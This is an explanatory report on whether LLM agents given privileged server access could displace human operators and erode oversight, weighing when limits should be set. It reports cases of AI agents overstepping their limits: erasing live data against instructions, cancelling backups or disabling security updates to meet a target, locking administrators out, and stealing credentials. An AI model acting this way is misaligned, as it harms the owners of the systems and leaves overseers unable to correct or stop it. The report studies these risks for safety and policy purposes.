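# Whether AI agents with privileged system access could displace human operators, and when to address the risk

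## What operators do, and what privileged access gives an agent

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses and carries out a series of actions using software tools. Companies have begun giving these agents work previously done by the people who keep computer systems running, and the agents tend to get the rights to change those systems as well. Some people worry that this could, over the years, leave humans unable to take back control. They disagree about when to act, and others think ordinary engineering caution is enough.

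### The work

An *operator* here is a person who keeps a computer system running and has the authority to change or stop it. The older form of the job is system administrator. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* (2025), counted about 331,500 network and systems administrators in the United States in 2024. They install and update software, repair networks, keep intruders out, add new users and set what each user may do, and some of them work nights and weekends. *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* in O*NET OnLine, a US database of occupations, gives general upkeep the highest importance score among their tasks, followed by backing up and recovering data, then finding and fixing faults.

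Site reliability engineering is a newer version of the same job. The *Introduction* to Google's book on the subject traces it to 2003, when a newly hired software engineer took charge of a team of seven and ran it by writing software to do what administrators did by hand. Google caps manual operational work at half of these engineers' time. An engineer on call should get at most two incidents in a shift of eight to twelve hours, because more than that leaves no time to repair the fault properly and write up what happened.

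According to the same chapter, roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. The changes operators make to repair a system can also break it, so they try a change on a few machines first, watch the results, and keep a way to reverse it.

Making changes requires privileged access, which means rights beyond an ordinary user's to change, delete or reconfigure a system, or to grant rights to others. On many servers one account, called root, can do nearly anything, including erasing the disk. *The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes how the company's engineers once needed root on many machines to run most commands. Because Google feared sophisticated attackers, it cut their rights to the minimum the job required. An engineer now sends a request to a small service on the machine, which checks whether that person may make that particular change and records the request. Permission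 to install software does not include permission to read the logs stored beside it. Security engineers call this rule least privilege, meaning that a user or program gets only the rights its task requires. Google applied it to trusted, skilled people well before anyone considered applying it to language models.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap it in a program that supplies a goal, a memory of earlier steps and a list of tools with descriptions. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, naming a tool and giving details such as which file to open, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model then makes its next request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something interrupts it.

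A tool that accesses a server has to present a credential, a secret key or token that works like a password for programs. The server checks the credential, not the reasoning behind the request, so an agent can do whatever its credential permits. If a developer lends an agent their own key, the server cannot distinguish between them, and if the agent deletes files, the records will show that the developer did it. In *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's use of AI in operations, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues therefore insist that agents have identities separate from people's and receive access only on demand, for the task at hand.

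A person with few access rights can also persuade an agent with many to do what that person could not do directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber-security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls this the "confused deputy" problem. In one of its hypothetical cases, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent can do both because it has write access to the whole file system, and the evidence in the logs is lost.

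"Access" covers both affordances and permissions, which the *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes. Affordances are the resources and openings through which a system could affect the world, and permissions are the authorisations to use them. For example, an agent with a network connection to a server and a read-only account can reach the server but isn't authorised to delete anything, though someone can change that with a single setting.

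### One full disk, four levels of access

Suppose that at three in the morning, the disk on a server running a shop's order database is 95% full. When it fills, the shop will stop taking orders. Somebody turned on detailed logging the previous afternoon to track down a bug and forgot to turn it off, so the log file has kept growing. The database's transaction logs, which it needs to recover after a crash, are stored beside that file and have similar names.

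At the lowest level, *explaining*, the agent has a read-only account. It reads the logs and reports what is using the space. The report may be wrong and waste half an hour of the operator's time. The agent may also expose customer data it had no need to read, or an outsider may steer its answer by planting text in a log entry. But the agent cannot alter the server, so its advice can damage the disk only if the operator acts on it. The operator can prevent this by checking the files or ignoring the advice.

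When *proposing*, the agent also writes out the command that would free the space. It has the same rights as before, but the operator now only has to judge a repair instead of working one out. If the command also removes the transaction logs, the operator is the last person who could notice, and a plausible command is easy to paste at three in the morning. A system at either of these two levels is an information-only system, which can read and report but has no rights to change anything.

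An agent *acting on approval* holds a credential that can delete files, but it must wait at an approval gate until a person consents. The operator reads a summary before approving, and can stop a bad deletion provided that the summary matches what the command will do and the operator is still reading the summaries. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want every tool that an agent uses to offer a dry run, which shows the effect of an action before anything changes. They also warn that engineers who must review machine-written code in bulk grow tired and approve it without checking it properly, and there is no obvious reason why people who approve repairs would be different. If the approval requirement is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the credential still lets the agent delete files without consent. The server can prevent this by rejecting any deletion that lacks a recorded approval.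 The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

At the highest level, *acting alone*, the agent has administrator rights and works while the operator sleeps. Companies want this because it usually goes well: the agent deletes the debugging log and the shop stays open. But if the forgotten setting is still on, the disk fills again at four, and the agent looks for other things that take up space. It finds the large nightly backup, and cancelling that would satisfy an instruction to keep the disk below 90%. The agencies describe a similar case, in which an agent told to maximize uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts. Nobody is awake to veto such a step, so only safeguards built beforehand can stop it, such as a tool that refuses to touch backups, an alarm, or a stop switch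 that works from a separate account. Google's stop switch, the "Red Button", lets engineers pause all agent actions under way and block new ones. Administrator rights can undermine these safeguards, since an account that can edit other accounts can, in principle, edit the operator's. The agencies would therefore forbid agents to change their own privileges and keep them away from the logs that record their actions.

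Conventional automation with privileged access can also do serious damage. Engineers at Google once set up a very large storage cluster so that the first disk in each machine stayed unused. A year later, an automated system took an unused first disk to mean that the machine held no data, and it wiped the entire cluster at once. Google says live copies elsewhere saved the data. An LLM agent can choose from a far wider range of actions, including ones nobody specified in advance, which makes it more useful in an unfamiliar fault but harder to test.

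Papapanagiotou and colleagues use their own scale, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where a system handles a whole incident and tries another remedy if the first fails. Explaining and proposing both fall under L1, and acting on approval is L2. A system can act alone from L3, but at that level only in well-defined cases with firm limits. That authority is much narrower than the administrator rights in the example.

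That gap shows that the top level combines two separate choices, whether a person must consent and how much the credential allows. An agent that can only compress old log files in one folder is fairly safe even if nobody approves its actions. If an agent has root access and needs approval to act, its safety depends on how carefully the approver checks each request. Google argued long before LLM agents that, for well-understood faults, it makes no sense to have a person press a button called "Allow system to continue to run", because people react too slowly. Least privilege addresses part of the concern about removing that button without requiring anyone to be on watch, but not all of it, because some repairs need broad rights.

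### Tasks, decisions and final authority

Displacement, the passing of work from operators to agents, can involve tasks, decisions or final authority. An agent takes over a task when it does the work itself, such as deleting data. It takes over a decision when it decides what to delete, or whether a problem is worth waking someone for. Final authority is the power to overrule the agent, change how it works, withdraw its credentials or switch it off. People lose that authority only when they can no longer do these things in practice, regardless of their formal roles.

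Software can take over almost all of operators' routine work while they keep final authority. Until 2009, when a main machine running Google's advertising databases failed, engineers had to move the work to a spare, which took 30 to 90 minutes. The team then wrote a program called Decider that finished the switch in under 30 seconds in 95% of cases. The time the team spent on routine operations fell by 95%. Decider also took over one narrow kind of decision, when to switch. The engineers kept final authority because they had written Decider and could rewrite it. They spent the hours they had saved on improving other parts of the infrastructure.

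Decider is a favorable example because the people who wrote it understood it completely. The same chapter of Google's book warns that people who stop doing a job by hand lose practice at it, and that the manual method itself may cease to exist. Operators can lose authority this way without anyone deciding to give it up. Job numbers are a poor guide to whether this is happening, because a company could halve its operations staff and still control its systems, or lose control without cutting any staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 4% fewer administrators in 2034 than in 2024, citing causes that include the automation of routine tasks, outsourcing, and the shift of some duties to software developers, but that projection concerns tasks rather than control.

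### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers many ordinary malfunctions. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by an international group of experts, limits the term to cases with "no clear path to regaining control".

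Stix and colleagues tried to bring order to this by reading 130 works on the subject. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then sorted events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold that the authors adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.
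- *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, as in human extinction. The other four belong here.

The paper classes a real case, in which a coding agent erased a company's live data against explicit instructions, as a deviation rather than a loss of control. It classes as bounded loss of control a fictional scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people regain the systems only gradually.

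Stix and colleagues' chart has no natural place for a lasting loss of authority that costs little today but is very hard to reverse, because they used the same cost estimate for persistence as for severity. They also left the gradual disempowerment of people out of their study as too uncertain. Under their definitions, as opposed to their dollar figures, a firm that could remove an agent from its servers only by rebuilding them over many months is past deviation, because containment is no longer easy, even if the cost stays far below $1.4 billion. The same condition across a country's power grid or payment systems would be bounded. It would be strict only if it were permanent and humanity as a whole lost its future as a result. They do allow that loss of control may happen gradually, which would make it hard to pinpoint when it occurs, especially in advance.

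There are three views on when to act. Some people think the danger begins when agents take on operational roles, meaning standing responsibility for running a system and the rights to do so, and would set limits at that step. Others would set limits earlier, while systems only explain and propose, because they think habits and dependence formed then will determine what is still possible later. A third group thinks ordinary safeguards such as least privilege, approval gates and staged deployment are enough, as long as people adjust them as evidence arrives.

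## The case that the danger comes with operational roles

Once an agent has an operational role, it can act without an operator, and in time the operator may come to need the agent. People who would set limits at that point can argue for them in six steps:

1. Agents become good enough to run computer systems.
2. Because agents are cheap and fast, companies give them wider rights.
3. People review less and less of what the agents do.
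4. Operators lose the skills and the working procedures they would need to take over.
5. The systems can no longer run without the agents.
6. When an agent then has a fault, or an aim nobody intended, correcting it is slow and expensive.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If each had, to use an invented figure, an 80% chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all six would be about 26% (0.8⁶). Someone can therefore find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

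### Better agents, wider rights

Agents can already do hours of software work on their own. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Newer models can do more. Anthropic thinks models could handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang".

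An even chance of success is far too low for a shop's order database, though, and much of an operator's value comes from fixing faults that nobody has seen before. If agents stayed good at routine repairs but unreliable at unfamiliar ones, companies would have to keep people who can run the systems by hand, and the first step of the argument would fail.

Waiting for human approval creates pressure to give agents wider rights. Freeing the disk might take the shop's agent ten seconds, but the repair takes twenty minutes if somebody must first wake up and read its request. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to add to this pressure, because companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind those that hand over more control, possibly until they could not compete at all.

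Developers already give up checks to work faster. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start with permission checks turned off. Among businesses and teams that replaced approval prompts with an automated check, the people using it finished about 25% more code changes. Those people may already have been more productive, and Anthropic sells the product, but managers who see the figure will want to try the automated check.

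Companies will widen an agent's access rights only while doing so saves more than it costs. One erased database can cost more than years of waiting for approvals, and if courts or insurers made companies bear such losses in full, many would keep those rights narrow. An agent with narrow rights may also work fast enough, since it can do little harm and so need not wait for approval.

### The arithmetic of review

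Suppose the shop grows into a large retailer whose agents make 1,000 changes a week to its servers, and an operator needs three minutes to read and approve each one. Review takes 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. The agents do well, so the retailer puts them in charge of more systems, and soon they make 10,000 changes a week. Review now takes 500 hours a week, or 12.5 people working 40 hours each. The agents need some more computing time to make the extra changes, but the retailer has to hire about eleven more people to review them, and every change waits until a reviewer reaches it.

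If the retailer checks only 5% of the changes, review takes 25 hours a week, half of what it took when the agents made a tenth as many changes. A manager can choose the 5% rate without deciding that review is unimportant.

Sampling is a weaker control than approval. An approver can stop a bad change before it happens, whereas someone checking a sample usually reviews changes that are already live. Sampling can reveal a mistake that an agent makes often, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. If ten of the 10,000 changes are harmful, there is a 60% chance that a random 5% sample will contain none of them.

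But full review may not be much better, because people get used to saying yes. Users of Claude Code, the coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid testers by replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the average rate, the retailer's 12.5 reviewers would catch one or two of the ten harmful changes.

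The testers had none of their own work at stake, so operators of a live system would probably do better. But software practitioners reported the same habit in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how they decide what agents may do. They said they had grown less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry.

Companies have begun to adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that having people approve every action is already hard to sustain, and that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to a person. Reviewing those actions is much better than reviewing a random sample. But someone has to judge which actions are risky, and if a program does it, the operator has handed over that decision too.

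This doesn't obviously make anyone less safe. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, so a company could cut human review and have fewer accidents. Claude Code's users also review plans much more carefully than individual requests, rejecting 39% of the plans it shows them and 3% of the requests. An operator who reads and questions one plan for the week may have more control than one who approves 10,000 commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that operators look after.

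There is good evidence that review of individual actions declines, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that people will stop noticing when the agents go wrong. Good automated checks and careful review of plans could prevent that, unless the checks have the same blind spots as the agents, which is a real possibility when one company makes both.

### Lost skills and dependence

Google's engineers warned that people who stop doing a job by hand get worse at it, and some studies of AI users suggest the same. Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss of skill can begin before the agents are ready, through what they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once companies expect to automate a job, they have less reason to train people for it, and young people have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people becomes a reason to automate.

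Procedures go out of date too. The retailer may keep written instructions for moving its database to a spare machine by hand, but they describe the system as it was when somebody last tested them. After a few months of 10,000 changes a week, the instructions may refer to servers that no longer exist.

A company can prevent both losses if its staff regularly run the system without agents and correct the instructions as they go. These exercises cost money every month and seem to bring no benefit until the agents fail, so they are easy to cut. But a company can choose to keep them, and a regulator could require them.

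A business can come to depend on agents even if its operators keep their skills. Four excellent operators cannot make 10,000 changes a week, so they cannot replace the agents if the retailer's business has come to need that many. This is *entrenchment*, in which so much depends on a technology that it has become difficult to change or remove. The owner may then put up with an agent that no longer does quite what the business needs.

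Some companies do return to human workers after handing work to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Klarna, a payments company that gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven minutes for people. Klarna slowed its hiring and its workforce shrank. Then service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire.

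Klarna is evidence against the claim that handing work to AI is a one-way process. But it was an easy case, because customer-service workers are fairly easy to find and a badly handled chat does not stop payments. A company that wants people to run its servers again may have to find workers who are scarcer, and keep the servers running while they learn the system.

Depending on agents in general is also less dangerous than depending on one agent. If the retailer could switch to another supplier's agent over a weekend, it could correct a fault that way. Conventional automation such as Google's Decider could cover some of the most important repairs in the meantime. The retailer would be stuck only if the switch took months, or if the new agent had the same fault.

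### When a fault is expensive to correct

Stix and colleagues describe in more general terms how this could lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could obtain without help, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once something sets it off. They compare this state, which can exist before anything has gone wrong, to sitting on a powder keg.

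AI agents could gain privileged access in two ways. People could grant it because they misjudge the system, accept the risk because the system is useful, or feel pressure from competitors. An agent could also get around its limits and take access that nobody meant to give it. The argument that the danger comes with operational roles requires only the first.

Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state because AI systems are becoming more capable and the rewards for using them in important places, with broad permissions, are growing. They recommend least privilege as a defence for now, but they do not expect it to last. They think that even if companies are careful at first, the prospect of economic gain will lead them to grant more access over time.

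Two kinds of malfunction could then act as the trigger: misalignment, in which the system's goals differ from what people intended, and "pure malfunction", in which the system fails for some other reason. As an example of the second kind, the paper describes how the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 explained the word "distribute" when users asked about the string "SolidGoldMagicarp". The string was so rare that the models had never learned to use it, and the mistake had nothing to do with their goals.

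That is why Stix and colleagues think danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment. A system with perfectly good goals would also have to avoid serious malfunctions throughout its service. Nobody could prove beforehand that it would, because engineers often don't know a malfunction is possible until it happens. A new model, task or set of permissions would raise the same uncertainty again, so they conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice".

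How worrying this is depends on the odds, which Stix and colleagues do not estimate. Some malfunction is practically certain, but most are as harmless as the odd string. The argument requires one that does great damage and gets past every safeguard. If the chance of that were 1% a year, it would be 26% over thirty years; at 0.1% a year, it would be 3%. Both rates fit the claim that it will happen "eventually", but they call for very different policies. Stix and colleagues also accept that good enough safeguards might prevent a catastrophe indefinitely, so part of their disagreement with people who trust ordinary engineering caution is about probabilities that neither side has.

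Within a single company, the last step fails if operators can stop an agent and undo its work without closing the business. To do this, they need backups they have tested by restoring them, credentials they can revoke within minutes, and a simpler fallback that can keep essential services running.

### Losing influence without a revolt

None of the six steps requires an AI system to want power, so they would be just as plausible if no AI system ever schemed to get it. Many accounts of AI catastrophe instead describe a system that has aims of its own, hides them, and seizes control when it is strong enough to win. Such a system might not need an operational role, since it could steal credentials. The two dangers overlap where a scheming agent already holds administrator rights, because it would then have less to steal.

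Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could displace people across society without any dramatic event, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend as customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats them badly enough loses revenue or has its orders ignored. States that live on oil money can listen less to their citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues take as a hint of what happens when the need for people weakens.

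If AI systems did most of the work, the need for people would weaken almost everywhere. People might still be rich, through shares or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities such as land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either outcome could happen without anyone planning it, because each company, government and customer adopts AI for its immediate benefits. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making every AI system do what its developers intend would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

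Operators have a little of this leverage. An administrator can refuse to read an employee's private mail or to wipe records before an inspection, and a company that cannot run without administrators has to take that into account. An agent might also refuse, but the company that trained it has decided what it will refuse.

Chin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what control is. They ask whether people can still set achievable goals and reliably reach them, while most writing on the subject is about whether people can restrain an AI system. To set and reach goals in this way, a person or organisation must be able to choose and change goals, notice what is happening and act on it, cope with obstacles, and keep the parts of the organisation working towards the same ends.

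On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If litigants swamp a court with fake evidence made by AI, the court can no longer do its job, even though the software that made the evidence controls nothing. The retailer has the same kind of problem, because its staff can easily check any one change but can't keep up with 10,000 a week.

The definition is also very broad. Chin and colleagues count missing a train as a loss of control, so their finding that AI already causes such losses is true but not very alarming. They make a more useful point when they say that losing control of a part does not always mean losing control of the whole. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Similarly, a retailer that loses control of its website may still be able to sell from its shops.

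### From one company to a whole society

Suppose all six steps happen at the retailer. Its agents fail, nobody can run the servers, and it goes bankrupt. That is a disaster for its staff and creditors, but its customers go to another shop. For the loss to be society-wide, something has to connect one company's failure to everybody else's, and that connection is the weakest part of the argument.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same incentives act on every company. This matters most for skills. Klarna could plan to rehire because some people still knew the work. If every company stopped training operators at about the same time, each might wrongly assume that it could hire some back in an emergency.

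Companies also share suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault in one supplier's model could stop agents at thousands of companies on the same day, including a company's rivals. The figure covers every use of these models, most of which has nothing to do with running servers, so it is better evidence of how such a failure could spread than of how exposed companies are now. The damage would be worst if the affected companies provided services that other businesses depend on, such as electricity, payments and cloud computing.

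These connections make a limited loss of control plausible, with great damage and a slow, difficult recovery. A permanent loss is much harder to reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation could fail, sets two conditions for it: people must lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence alone meets neither condition, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules.

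People might also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that theories of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it down. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies have conflicts and political movements. People may react to what they expect AI to do long before it happens, so he expects trends to branch and sometimes reverse.

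Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organise. They worry that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. They also think a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. For example, if the government taxes AI profits and shares out the money, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. This explains how resistance could fail, but does not show that it usually would. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco, after a long delay and many deaths. The criticism is strongest against anyone who treats gradual disempowerment as the expected outcome.

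Another objection is that owners and governments keep legal and physical power even if AI agents run the computer systems. Directors can cancel a contract, a court can order a shutdown, and the police can enter a data centre and cut the power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, similarly argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If the agents do what their owners want, the owners have gained power. That may be bad for everyone else, but the problem is then that some people have too much control over others.

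The practical reply is that a right to switch something off is of little use to someone who would face serious disruption by using it. A hospital director may have every legal right to shut down the agents that run the hospital's computers. If the staff can no longer admit patients or dispense drugs without those computers, the director will tolerate a lot before shutting the agents down. This reply is good up to a point, but a government that expected enough harm from leaving the agents on could decide to accept the disruption.

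Kulveit and colleagues reply that legal and physical power also rests on people. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, governments need citizens' taxes, and people write and interpret the law. If AI systems took over that work too, elections could continue but have less and less effect. The loss could then become permanent, but this argument requires far more automation than agents running servers. Someone could accept all six steps about operators, expect some very expensive failures, and still reject it.

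Both replies apply when the state owns the servers. A government that wants to shut something down uses computers to send the order, freeze bank accounts and dispatch police. If only agents can run those computers, the government needs the agents' cooperation to act against them.

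## The case for acting while systems only retrieve information

Suppose the shop's agent still has its read-only account. It explains what is filling the disk and proposes a command, and an operator does everything else. Some people would set limits at this point. They can accept all six steps of the argument about operational roles and still think it puts the decision too late, because by then savings, competition and lost skills all make a limit harder to agree on.

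This report reconstructs the case by applying other authors' arguments to the moment before an agent receives its first right to change anything. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in 1980 why late control is expensive. Stix and colleagues want early controls on what AI systems can reach and do. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, opposes a pause in development but recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. Many agents can already make changes, but the same reasoning applies to any further right that a company has yet to grant.

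### What is cheaper early on

If the owner switches off a read-only agent, the operators work more slowly, but they still hold all the credentials and run all the commands. If the agent has been deleting files for two years, the owner might have bought smaller disks, because the agent keeps them clear, and dropped the night shift. Revoking the agent's credential would still take a few minutes, but the owner would then need more storage and new night staff. An owner who had never let the agent delete files would have paid for the night shift all along, but would not have to rebuild it in a hurry.

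Once an agent has the right to delete files, the burden of argument also shifts. A manager who wants to grant the right must show that it is worthwhile, but an operator who later wants to withdraw it must persuade colleagues whose work relies on it. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes a similar pattern in environmental law, where regulators try to control products after companies have sold them widely and many people have an interest in keeping them. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. But Parson also finds that control tends to catch up when people understand how the harm arises. Acting late is acceptable in such cases, as long as nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

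While an agent only proposes commands, a company can cheaply test the rules it plans to impose once the agent can act. Suppose one rule would let the agent delete files only in the debugging folder. The company can collect 1,000 proposed commands and check which ones the rule would have blocked. The rule is too strict if it would have blocked 200 sound repairs, and too loose if it would have allowed the command that removes the transaction logs. The company can find either mistake before it affects a customer's order. But this test can't show what the agent would do after its own commands have run, such as deleting the backups when the disk fills up again. Testing that requires a copy of the server on which the agent can act, which costs more but still puts no customer's order at risk.

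The record from the read-only period can also mislead the people who later decide whether to let the agent act alone. Suppose the agent proposes 500 repairs in a year and the operator quietly corrects ten that would have done damage. The manager sees a year without accidents and may conclude that the agent is ready to act alone, although the operator's corrections prevented the damage. The manager is less likely to make this mistake if the company has counted the corrections and decided in advance what evidence would justify the new permission. Setting conditions early is therefore worthwhile even for someone who fully expects to grant it.

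### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) set out the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

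Collingridge used the car as his example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now the harms are plain, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them as well.

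The dilemma only partly supports acting early, because it implies that a limit on agents is easy to impose now but that nobody can be sure which limit to choose.

Collingridge considered attempts at better prediction hopeless, so he looked for ways to make later change easier. Genus and Stirling think that writers on responsible innovation cite his dilemma but neglect this answer to it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, and correct before they do much damage. In practice this meant choosing options with low fixed costs, keeping several technologies available, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding decisions that people cannot take in small steps. He admitted that this flexibility is expensive, partly because small units lose the savings that come with size.

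He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the forecast comes true. Something similar could happen at the retailer. Managers expect to need 10,000 changes a week and give agents the rights to make them. Developers find that getting a change made now takes almost no effort, so they ask for 10,000 a week. The managers conclude they were right to bring in the agents and could not do without them.

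Collingridge's work supports early arrangements that keep later changes easy more than it supports early prohibitions. A company following his advice might let an agent act on one server first, with a credential that expires after ninety days unless someone renews it, and keep a second way of clearing the disk. A permanent ban on agents that can change anything would fit his advice less well. A ban can also be a mistake, and one that is hard to discover because nobody sees the repairs the agents would have made.

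Croy objects that nobody can tell, early on, how much effort correctability is worth. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the value of a system for monitoring air pollution, because nobody expected the pollution. Mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial, and when a problem is urgent, a less flexible approach may be reasonable. Croy would settle for ensuring that some of the options under development are easy to correct.

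Collingridge held that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without forecasting how it will interact with the world. This is largely true of servers, because an operator can measure now how long it takes to revoke a credential and restore a backup. But to decide how much to spend on cutting a six-hour restoration to one hour, the operator has to estimate how often agents will go wrong and how badly. Croy is therefore right that some prediction is unavoidable.

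### A rule for deciding

A simple model shows which predictions matter. Suppose an early limit costs E, and the risk it guards against is real with probability p. If the risk is real and is not prevented, the company pays L to repair its systems late and suffers harm H in the meantime. The early limit has probability r of being well aimed. If it is, it prevents both the late repair and the harm; otherwise it does nothing.

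On average, waiting costs p × (L + H). Acting early costs E, plus p × (1 − r) × (L + H) because the limit may miss. Acting early is therefore cheaper when

E < p × r × (L + H)

As an invented example, suppose E is 1, L is 6, H is 14 and p is 0.1. If r is 0.6, the right side is 1.2 and the company should act early. If r is 0.4, the right side is 0.8 and it should wait. The break-even value of r is 0.5. Two managers who agree about the size and likelihood of the danger and the burden of the limit could still disagree about what to do because one has slightly more faith in the people writing the rule.

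The result also depends on p, the likelihood of the danger. If p were 0.2, a limit with only a 25% chance of being well aimed would break even. If p were 0.04, even a perfectly aimed limit would not be justified. And if the harm H is something like a permanent loss of control over a society, it can be so large that the rule would justify almost any limit. The rule is little help then, because the answer comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm, and nobody can estimate either.

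The rule also has no separate term for the benefits lost by imposing a limit. If the repairs the agent would have made are worth 0.5, the total loss from the limit is 1.5, and the limit is not worth imposing even when r is 0.6. A poorly targeted limit can also cause harm, for example if engineers get around it by lending the agent their personal keys.

The rule's other omissions favour acting early. It assumes that the company sets a limit once and never adjusts it. Suppose that r is 0.4, but the company notices half of its badly aimed limits in time and corrects them at little cost. The chance of ending up with a good limit rises to 0.7, and the right side of the rule rises from 0.8 to 1.4. As Collingridge argued, a company can gain more by correcting its mistakes than by trying to forecast a little better.

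The most important omission is that people learn while they wait. With r at 0.6, acting now gains the company 0.2 on average. If another year of watching the read-only agent would raise r to 0.7, acting then would gain 0.4, provided the limit was still as easy to impose. Waiting is better unless the company is more likely than not to come to depend on an agent with wider rights within the year. Someone who expects companies to grant those rights within months should therefore act now, but someone who expects it to take a decade can keep watching.

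### Learning by waiting and by doing

Economists have studied this trade-off in more general models, and their answers depend on how they assume people learn about the risks. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about them over time, and finds that society should adopt the technology gradually. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) considers the case where regulators learn only from real use. Delay then teaches them nothing, and faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if it is reversible.

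A third model, from *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), allows both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than the rest of society. The policy that performs best in the worst case is a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Of the policies that perform equally well in the worst case, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. For the retailer, the cap might let agents change ten servers this quarter and a hundred the next if nothing has gone wrong.

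*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) examines the same choice between waiting and acting early in climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but they should act early when they learn slowly and a tipping point could come quickly.

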